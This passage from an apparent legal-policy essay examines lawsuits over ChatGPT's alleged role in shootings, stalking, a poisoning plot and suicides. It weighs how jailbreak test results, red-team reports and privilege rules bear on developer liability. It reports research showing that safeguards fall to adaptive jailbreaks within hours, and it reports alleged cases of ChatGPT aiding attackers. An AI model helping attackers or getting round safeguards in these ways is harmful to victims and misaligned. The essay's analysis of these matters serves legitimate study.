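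Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes OpenAI's three reasons for sealing. The first was the RCMP's continuing investigation, but neither the RCMP nor any other British Columbia authority had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. The second was the province's privacy law, but nobody there had asserted a privacy interest. The third was the Stored Communications Act, an American law that limits when companies can disclose their users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had shown neither that this law applies to ChatGPT nor that the company could not consent to disclosure.

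Corley's finding on the Stored Communications Act could matter most in other cases. A developer that could use the act to withhold conversations would have a strong defense against attempts to find out what its model told an attacker. Other judges don't have to follow her finding, which was only that OpenAI had not made its case.

The judge allowed two narrow kinds of redaction, for practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons and for references to third parties. She rejected the plaintiffs' own request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

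The order required the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on December 8, along with most of their papers opposing the move to Canada. The complete logs are in a separate exhibit, and the two sides had 14 days to propose how much of that exhibit to seal. The logs would let outsiders check the refusal count and calculate the missing refusal rate, whereas the amended complaints contain only the conversations the plaintiffs chose to quote.

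Corley's order is about public access, so it doesn't decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or took enough care. It also doesn't require OpenAI to release its investigators' notes.

### The Florida State University shooting

In Tumbler Ridge the plaintiffs' best record is a flag. In Florida a widow is suing partly because, she says, there wasn't one.

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised the accused gunman on his choice of weapon and on when and where he would find the most victims. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

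In her complaint in *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi alleges that a user's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was about to hurt people. She says ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to. She argues that a safe product would have flagged the conversations for human review.

OpenAI has told the court that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360. The lack of a flag suggests that OpenAI's staff did not know, but the jury would also have to consider what a reasonable monitoring system would have caught.

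An expert could test this by running the old conversations through a classifier that judges whole conversations instead of single messages. Suppose it flags the gunman only at a setting that also flags 1 in 1,000 of a service's 100 million users. Reviewing those 100,000 people at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, or four people's work for a year. A large company could easily afford that. The harder part would be deciding what to do about the thousands who looked worrying but had no plan to hurt anyone. Hindsight could also bias the test.

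Joshi also alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 despite internal warnings that it engaged users in a sycophantic and manipulative way. If she can prove this, it would show that the company ignored safety advice. It would be weaker evidence about a shooting, because the alleged warnings did not concern the model helping a user plan an attack.

Two defenses could end the case before a jury considers any of this. Joshi expects OpenAI to claim immunity under Section 230 and argues that the law doesn't apply because ChatGPT produces its own answers instead of hosting other people's content. She has also told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

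### Flags for a different danger

In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a stalking case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a user's chat logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports Doe's claim that OpenAI had previously deactivated the man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, not stalking. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, citing TechCrunch, reports that she counts this as one of three warnings she says OpenAI ignored.

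A flag like this may show that OpenAI had reason to look at the account, but it doesn't show that anyone there knew the user was a danger to Doe. A record that a reviewer had opened the conversations and seen her name would be much better evidence of that. Doe alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people named in his chat logs, so the record of who read those logs, and when, is especially important to her case.

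The same problem arises in the suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and the man's estate later sued in federal court. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the later suit, arguing that it largely duplicated the first (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). Judge Richard Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about.

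Seeborg's point suggests that the same records could help one suit more than the other. If OpenAI's records showed only that the man seemed suicidal, they would help his estate more than his mother's. If they showed that he had come to see his mother as an enemy, they would help her estate too. Records showing only that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions would help both, but a court might find them too general to prove that OpenAI knew of either risk. Seeborg was commenting on what plaintiffs must prove, not finding that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

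The label on a flag matters for developers because, if the system records only "violence," the company's lawyers can argue that nobody knew whom the user might hurt. But the jury could still find that a careful reviewer would have read more than the label.

### The alleged murder plot

James Gates, a North Carolina man, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 5, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April for insufficient evidence. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that Gates accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety.

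According to the complaint, she said she was asking about a poisonous plant to protect herself, because her husband might use it on her. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT answering, and at one point telling her that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". If the screenshots are genuine and complete, her explanation worked much like the factory attacker's claim to be a security tester, whether or not she meant it as a trick. Gates's lawyers could ask whether OpenAI's red team had tried similar stories and what it did about those that worked.

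Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports OpenAI's reply that it banned the user and gave the police information for their investigation. The reported statement gives no date for the ban. If OpenAI banned her after the conversations and the alleged poisoning, the ban shows how the company responds to a known case, but not whether its safeguards were good enough when she asked. The ban would probably not help Gates prove carelessness either, because it would be a fix made after the injury.

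The case also shows why a developer's logs can matter more than a user's. Gates says he found a handwritten note about lethal doses that began with reminders to "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT". If someone deleted the conversations, OpenAI's copies, assuming it still has them, may be the only full record. They could help either side, since the deleted messages might or might not include refusals.

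Causation may be the hardest thing for Gates to prove. He fell ill from an unknown cause months before he found the note. He would have to show that he was poisoned and that ChatGPT's answers contributed to it. Prosecutors have already decided they lacked the evidence for a criminal case.

### Suits over harm to users

Many of the suits against AI companies concern harm to users themselves rather than misuse against others. But they test the same kinds of record, and some began before the suits over misuse.

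In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbots. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling allowed the plaintiff to seek evidence about the product's design but did not decide whether the design was defective or the company was careless.

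The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI's answer that November was an early version of its defense in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI also pointed to messages in which he described having suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT.

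A suggestion to seek help is better evidence of care in the Raine case than in Tumbler Ridge, because the person who received it was also the person in danger. But even a hundred referrals to a crisis line would be much weaker evidence if ChatGPT also encouraged him to harm himself in between, and a jury would want to read the chats in order. The parents' amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, begins with strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. The chats could help OpenAI against those claims only by casting doubt on the defect or on whether it caused the harm.

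California has grouped related chatbot suits in a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, so that one judge can manage them together. This could make safeguard records easier to use, because if the judge orders a developer to produce its tests of a model, plaintiffs in the other suits may not have to fight for the same documents. But if a developer convinces the judge that its records are privileged, that ruling could apply to all the plaintiffs.

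### Safety claims as alleged deception

State attorneys general can also compare safety records with what the company told the public. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, while failing to warn that it could be dangerous. The Florida Attorney General wants damages and an end to practices he calls deceptive and dangerous. Prosecutors in his office are also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State shooting, which they opened after reading the gunman's chat logs. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed suits that also treat published safety claims as deception.

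A safety claim is evidence of what the company knew or could have done in a negligence suit, but when a state sues for deception, the claim itself is the alleged wrong. The state generally has to show that the claim would mislead consumers. It doesn't have to prove that the company owed a duty to a shooting victim or that better safeguards would have stopped the gunman, the two points on which OpenAI's defenses in the shooting cases are strongest.

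The developer's private test results then become the main evidence. For example, a developer might advertise that its model "blocks requests for ransomware" when its classifier blocks 97% of old jailbreaks but only 80% of new ones. The 80% rate might be acceptable in a negligence case if nobody could do better at a reasonable cost. But in a deception case, the state could argue that the advertisement was misleading however hard the developer had tried. The developer would probably fare better if it had published both figures.

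Private plaintiffs make similar arguments. The *Winters Complaint* (2026), a suit over a user's health, alleges that OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT-4o had guardrails and escalation mechanisms for people in medical crises, and that these failed a man named Scott. A real safeguard can fail, so one failure doesn't prove the public statement was false. The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI's records showed that the escalation mechanism did not exist or had failed in most tests.

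Specific statements are also easier to check against records than general ones. After the first Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI said that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence. This would be hard to prove false because it describes an attitude more than a result. But in a blog post at about the same time, the company wrote that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". An investigator could use OpenAI's files to count the accounts that staff judged to meet this threshold and see how many the company reported. OpenAI would then have to explain why it hadn't reported the rest.

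## Whether good test results mean that misuse is prevented

The hospital developer's 97% test result deserves weight in court only if developers with better results have less misuse. Nobody can check this directly, because misuse that gets past a developer's safeguards is often missing from its records too. The next best evidence comes from outsiders who attack safeguards that a developer has already tested.

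### Five tests of one model

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has unusually full test results. OpenAI measured how often the model itself refused cyber jailbreaks, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds two tests of the safeguards around the model. In one, OpenAI ran its monitoring system on deliberately difficult cyber cases. In the other, it used over 700,000 hours of computing time on AI chips to search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. The model solved 10% of the tasks with that jailbreak at first, so OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and tested the jailbreak again.

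The fourth test comes from the research organization FAR.AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,500 fixed attacks, which do not change in response to what the model does. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

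UK AISI ran the fifth test in several rounds before the launch. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording, and immediately see how the classifiers had labeled each attempt.

| Tester | Measure | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber jailbreak requests that the model itself refused | 59% |
| OpenAI | Difficult cyber cases that the monitoring system caught | 80.6% |
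| OpenAI | Hacking tasks solved with its best automated jailbreak, after the fixes | 0% |
| Timm and colleagues | Universal jailbreaks among 1,500 fixed attacks | None |
| UK AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks | Found in every round, often within hours |

If a defense lawyer told a jury that 1,500 attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, the plaintiff's lawyer could reply that government testers had found one in every round. Both statements would be true. The results may differ partly because FAR.AI began testing after OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. But UK AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

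FAR.AI's result shows that copying known tricks is probably not enough to break GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, but UK AISI's shows that skilled people who can see why each attempt failed will get past them. A determined criminal would adapt as the UK testers did, but would probably need longer without being able to see why attempts failed.

Test results conflicted in the same way for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, according to The Decoder, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. FAR.AI later tested the model with fixed attacks and found no universal jailbreak.

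### Attackers adapt

The best evidence on fixed tests is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. It tested 12 published defenses with attacks that the researchers designed for each defense and kept improving. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. One defense that had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test let through 96% of the new ones.

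The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, who beat every defense they faced. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

These figures are not forecasts for commercial products. The researchers tested each defense separately, while large developers combine several. They also used a lot of computing power, and in some tests they could see a detector's confidence scores. Many of the defenses were also meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads for an innocent user. The finding that still applies to misuse is that a near-zero success rate for old attacks was almost no guide to how often new ones succeeded.

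*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign covering 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each model, which is up to 100 successes per model. Yet the study concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

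Even a perfect score on a fixed test leaves a lot of room. FAR.AI drew its 1,000 random attacks from over 100 million possible combinations. With no successes in 1,000 tries, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, and

0.3% × 100 million = 300,000 working combinations.

A bad test result is much more informative than a good one. Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 among the random attacks and 385 among the 500 that the red-teamer designed. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 and 231. They estimate that an attacker with their tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They also say that developers could prevent these failures with publicly described methods that competitors already use.

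A plaintiff could compare those methods to the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. The developer might correctly answer that nobody checked whether the jailbroken answers were accurate, but it could not safely assume that they were useless. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the finding in their title, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, and OpenAI got a consistent result in its own test. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

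### The product on sale differs from the one in the test

After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. UK AISI then tried to check the final version but couldn't, because of a configuration problem in the deployed product. UK AISI's public result is therefore for an earlier version of the safeguards than the one customers got.

A test can also use different settings from those most customers use. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where the model thinks least before answering, because most use happens there. FAR.AI mostly used high settings, which generally make a model harder to jailbreak, and screened GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 at medium. Its clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't cover the lowest settings.

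A test result may not apply once the safeguards change. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, before Anthropic changed the biology safeguards in August. The new version may be just as hard to break, but we can't tell from the July result. A newer model isn't always safer. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on Grok 4.3 and none that worked on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the newer model did about as badly or worse.

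Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A report that outside testers found no serious problem is weak evidence that none exists if they had only three days to look.

Public documents can also make safeguards look stronger than the private records do. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review concerns misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, rather than misuse by customers, but it still gives courts a reason to ask for the full file.

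### Test sets leave out common kinds of harm

Developers and testers concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and hacking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, the head of UK AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A report that gave only the first figure would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a jury in a case about another kind of harm.

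In cases like the shootings in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University, the danger is in who is asking and why, which a developer has to work out from whole conversations. FAR.AI's test covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. For half of its test set, the researchers deliberately left out requests that become ordinary once the stated purpose is removed, such as a question about getting a gun for a mass shooting, because they wanted requests whose answers are dangerous whoever asks. Fable 5's clean score is therefore not evidence that it would handle a future gunman well.

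FAR.AI also tested only direct chat, but much serious hacking now involves agents that carry out long tasks. Some of the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 worked in such tasks, including finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them.

### Banned accounts show detection

Developers also publish threat reports about accounts they have caught and banned. These reports are attractive evidence because they concern real criminals, but a ban usually follows misuse or an attempt at it. OpenAI, for example, may send an account that passes a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and can then restrict, suspend or ban it. Until then, what the user can get from the model depends on the other safeguards.

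Anthropic titled one such report "Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign". Timm and colleagues cite the same report as an example of a government using a model for cyberattacks. Both descriptions can be right, since a ban can stop a campaign after it has already done damage.

The number of bans is also hard to interpret, because it rises when monitoring improves and when misuse increases. A developer could make it more useful by having testers pose as criminals on ordinary accounts. Suppose monitoring catches 40 of 50 such accounts, and the developer bans 200 real ones in the same period. If real criminals are about as easy to catch as the testers, there were

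200 / 0.8 = 250

accounts misusing the model, and 50 of them escaped. The developer should also count the harmful answers each test account got before its ban. If the average was zero, the safeguards prevented misuse. If it was twelve, they mostly detected it.

Even an early ban may not last, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account showed.

### Safeguards have made attacks harder

Safeguards can still make systems harder to break. The red-team head said in the talk that UK AISI had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from ten minutes for one model to seven hours for another. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort between models released six months apart. The red-team head attributed the increase to targeted investment by the companies, such as in separate classifiers, and said that a model's general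 ability had little to do with it.

FAR.AI's experience is similar. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it announced that it had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Within a year, its fixed attacks found no universal jailbreak in those models' successors. The methods differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but FAR.AI has no obvious reason to flatter the developers. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defenses against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

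Adding hours to the time needed to beat a safeguard matters because most people give up. Suppose 200 people would spend ten minutes trying to get ransomware from a model, but only five of them have the skill and patience for seven hours. A safeguard that takes seven hours to beat would stop the other 195, even though a red team would report breaking it.

This benefit disappears if one of the five posts the jailbreak online and the developer is slow to fix it. It never fully exists for models that people can download, because nobody can patch the copies already in circulation. *Security Stress Test*, another FAR.AI publication, reports that an old, publicly known bypass worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model.

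Some of the 195 will also try another company's model. A developer with strong safeguards can show that it took care and that its own model did less harm, even though the total number of attacks falls by much less.

### Which measures predict resistance

The most useful number is the time or money that skilled, adaptive testers need to get dangerous help from the current product, for the kind of harm in the lawsuit. It roughly measures how well the safeguard serves its purpose of making attackers give up. The number still needs a note on what the testers had access to, since six hours for testers who can see the monitor's reasoning may correspond to much longer for attackers who can't.

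Retests after a fix are the next strongest evidence, provided the testers try new variations. OpenAI's drop from 10% to 0% was for one jailbreak, and UK AISI kept finding others. A high failure rate on an unchanging test is also strong evidence, but only that the safeguard is weak.

Several common test figures are weak evidence that misuse is prevented. Hours of testing measure effort, and people still found universal jailbreaks in about an afternoon after 700,000 hours of computing had gone into testing. A model's own refusal rate leaves out the effect of classifiers. With them, a model that refused only 59% of cyber jailbreaks withstood FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks. The number of vulnerabilities found depends on how many people looked for them. UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 in AI agents, but that total does not show how hard any of them was to find.

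Even a count of successful jailbreaks needs severity ratings to show how much dangerous misuse was possible. Anthropic has Fable 5 block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, so some jailbreaks unlock only harmless material. Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation praised Fable 5's safeguards, but the report included no testing hours or success rates, so a plaintiff's expert can't check that assessment.

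In the hospital case, a finding that expert testers needed 40 hours, in German as well as English, to get working ransomware from the version on sale would be a much better record than the 97% figure. It would be good evidence of care up to day 0. From then on, as with the 97% figure, the assessment of care would depend on how well the reported bypass worked.

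## Whether liability makes companies write less down

If expert testers had needed ten minutes instead of 40 hours to get ransomware from the hospital developer's model, its engineers would have wanted a full written report, with the prompts that worked and a list of possible fixes. The hospital group's lawyers would have wanted it too, because it would prove that the developer knew about the weakness. A lawyer for the developer might foresee this and ask the testers to explain their findings by phone instead.

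Suppose a written report would halve the chance of a $40 million attack, from 8% to 4%, because more engineers would understand the problem. If the attack happened anyway, the report would raise the hospital group's chance of winning its lawsuit from 40% to 90%. The developer's expected liability is

8% × 40% × $40 million = $1.28 million without the report, and

4% × 90% × $40 million = $1.44 million with it.

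The developer saves $160,000 by not writing the report, even though the report would prevent $1.6 million in expected harm. This is because the report would only halve the chance of an attack but would more than double the chance that the developer loses the lawsuit if one happens. The calculation leaves out punitive damages, which would strengthen the incentive to write nothing, and the damage an attack would do to the developer's reputation, which would weaken it.

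### How mock jurors treated companies that weighed costs against lives

*Corporate Risk Analysis*, a 2000 paper by the economist Kip Viscusi, reported an experiment on whether jurors punish companies for studying a risk. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 a car. The company didn't make the change, and a court awarded $800,000 in compensation for a death. Participants then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to add any.

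Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done before it decided. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports the results below. The last two rows come from a follow-up with 206 people, which Viscusi first described in *Punitive Damages*.

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
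| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, as courts did | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that put the highest value on a life, $3 million, faced the largest award. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated that figure as an amount their award had to exceed.

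At $3 million a life, the change would have saved lives worth $30 million at a cost of $40 million, so the Hand formula would not have required it. But Viscusi writes that economists at about that time valued a life at roughly $7 million, which would make the change worth $70 million. Participants may therefore have been right to think the company should have made it. That does not explain why the median award rose tenfold between groups, since the company made the same choice every time.

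No group read about a company that found a danger and fixed it promptly, so the experiment does not show that jurors punish testing. In the factory case, the document closest to what the experiment tested is the engineer's estimate of what a fix would cost, not the red-team report. The participants also answered a survey rather than deliberating as a jury. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result was unsurprising given the public anger at Ford, which had rejected an $11 safety change to its Pinto because of a similar calculation.

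Real juries have reacted similarly. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car, and had a GM memo that put the benefit of preventing such fires at about $2.40 a car. Another jury had ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million over a door latch that would have cost 50 cents a car to improve, plus $100,000 for tooling. Judges later cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion and overturned the Chrysler one, but a company's lawyers would still remember the original verdicts.

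Viscusi thinks carmakers responded by giving up such analyses. When GM recalled cars in 2014 over an ignition switch linked to 13 deaths, its own 315-page investigation report mentioned no safety studies of the switch. GM had also told staff to avoid the word "defect". This fits his theory, but GM could have neglected the switch for other reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an analysis was never done or just never written down.

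### What lawyers do after a data breach

Cybersecurity provides more direct evidence. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. After a breach, the insurer often sends the company straight to a law firm, which hires the technical investigators so that privilege is more likely to cover their work.

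All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations, because if investigators list nine improvements and the company makes only three, the next plaintiff will ask about the other six.

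Investigators said putting less in writing made companies less secure. Technical staff had no document to show managers when they asked for money, and advice got garbled as lawyers passed it on. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses over the phone. Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, though some disagreed.

Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company had done well. If AI developers do the same, their files will make their safeguards look better than they are. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests, 60 go well and 40 badly, and staff write up 90% of the good results but only 25% of the bad ones. The files will contain 54 good reports and 10 bad ones, so 84% of the reports will be good. A plaintiff's lawyer could look for unreported tests by comparing the reports with the testers' invoices and the model's usage logs.

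Red-teaming before release is more like the security tests companies run before any breach, and Schwarcz and colleagues found much less harm in those tests. Most people they interviewed thought the benefits of testing easily outweighed the legal risk. But some lawyers toned down the results. One who received an assessment full of red warnings told the testers to leave it as a draft.

If AI developers behave similarly, they will keep red-teaming but describe the results more mildly, and the records most likely to be missing will be those that explain how a particular misuse happened. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common any of these practices are. They also suggest that, although few breaches lead to lawsuits, breach lawyers exaggerate the danger, partly because the fear brings them business.

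### When courts refuse privilege

Lawyers became more cautious after courts ordered several companies to hand over breach reports. Many federal courts decide whether a report counts as preparation for a lawsuit by asking whether the company would have produced much the same document anyway.

| Case | Record | Protected? | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Report for its lawyers | Yes | A separate investigation served the payment card companies |
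| Experian (2017) | Investigator's report | Yes | The company's response team got only a redacted copy |
| Premera (2019) | Security audits from before the breach | No | The audits were normal business |
| Capital One (2020) | Investigator's report | No | It went to the board and dozens of technical staff |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Report for its lawyers | No | The company really wanted security advice |
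| Rutter's (2021) | Investigator's report | No | Litigation was not the main reason for it |

The law firm Clark Hill had tried to copy Target's approach. According to Wilson Sonsini, Clark Hill argued that its usual security vendor had investigated for business purposes while a second company worked for its lawyers. The court ordered Clark Hill to produce the second company's report. Alston & Bird (2021) explain that the court thought Clark Hill had really hired that company for security expertise, not legal advice.

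A red-team report written before a model's release would probably not be protected from disclosure under the Capital One and Experian rulings, because a developer needs the report whether or not anyone sues. A law that requires the testing doesn't make the report privileged either. But after an incident, the rulings give lawyers an incentive to keep reports from the engineers who need them, because a report is more likely to stay secret if fewer engineers see it.

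Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig now advise companies to assume that privilege won't cover their communications with breach investigators. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the lawyers suggest giving important updates by phone when possible.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Plaintiffs can use a company's own research against it, as they did with Meta, which owns Instagram. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked Meta's internal studies of teenagers. On one slide, researchers had written that Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. When states sued in 2023, they cited internal research as evidence that Meta knew about harms it was playing down in public.

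On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta also agreed to change both products. It is unclear from the settlement how much of the payment was due to the research, since the states also had evidence about how Meta designed its products.

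Some evidence suggests that Meta restricted research after the leak. In 2025 current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on such topics since 2022. The same year, a District of Columbia judge ruled that privilege did not cover some messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit their findings. The judge applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

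Other evidence is less relevant. Plaintiffs allege that Meta stopped a project in 2020 after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta says the study's method was flawed. Meta stopped the project before the leak, so the leak can't have caused the decision.

AI companies have good reason to notice the Meta case. The eight state suits filed against OpenAI in October repeat many of the claims against Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite whistleblowers and internal watchdogs as evidence that OpenAI should have known its products were dangerous.

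It is much harder to tell whether AI developers already write less down. Some American law firms advertise red-teaming under privilege. This suggests the firms expect demand, but not that leading developers are buying the service. Developers still publish results that could hurt them in court, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's low refusal rate for cyber jailbreaks and outside experts' success against one of Anthropic's systems. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits allege that staff made a clear recommendation, not that they kept quiet. But testers may have said things on calls that don't appear in the published results.

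### Keeping later fixes out of evidence

In federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits the use of later fixes to prove a defect, carelessness or a failure to warn. Plaintiffs can still use a fix to contradict a witness. They can also use it to prove that precautions were feasible or that the company controlled the product, if the company disputes that point.

The rule encourages repairs and does little harm to victims' cases, because they can still use evidence of everything the company knew before the repair. It does much less to encourage candor. Many federal courts apply it only to the repair and admit evidence of the investigation that led to it. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar rule for responses to breaches but warn that it might not cover recommendations the company rejected, which are the ones lawyers most want to keep out of written records.

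Rule 407 also fits AI badly because one bypass can have many victims. The developer in the hospital case made its fix on day 24, after the attack on day 17, so the hospital group couldn't use the fix to prove carelessness. If somebody used a variation of the bypass against a school on day 30, the rule would not stop the school from using the fix as evidence, because the developer made it before the school's injury. Both the hospital group and the school could use the report from day 0 and the confirmation on day 3.

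### A privilege for self-criticism

Some American courts have recognized a privilege for self-critical analysis, which lets an organization withhold frank reviews of its own conduct. It dates to a 1970 case about a hospital's staff reviews. Courts that accept the privilege usually ask whether the public benefits from such reviews, whether disclosure would discourage them, and whether the organization kept the review confidential.

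Many courts reject the privilege or read it narrowly. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident, on the grounds that companies have plenty of other reasons to do them. Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews about testing before a breach support that view.

In the example of the $40 million attack, a privilege would keep the hospital group's chance of winning at 40% even if the developer wrote the report. The developer would then write it, because its expected liability would fall to $0.64 million. Victims would bear an expected $0.96 million in uncompensated losses. Without a privilege, they would bear $1.92 million if the developer wrote nothing, but only $0.16 million if it wrote a report they could use. A privilege therefore helps victims only if the developer would not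 otherwise have written the report.

Schwarcz and colleagues try to limit that drawback. Their proposed privilege would cover only the response to an incident, and companies would have to disclose specified facts about the breach separately. A company could share its report with insurers and regulators without losing the privilege.

For AI, the scope of the privilege would depend largely on what counts as an incident. If the incident is the ransomware attack, the privilege begins on day 17 and the hospital group can still see the earlier log entries. If it is the first report of the bypass, the privilege begins on day 0 and covers most of the evidence that the developer knew about the bypass and waited.

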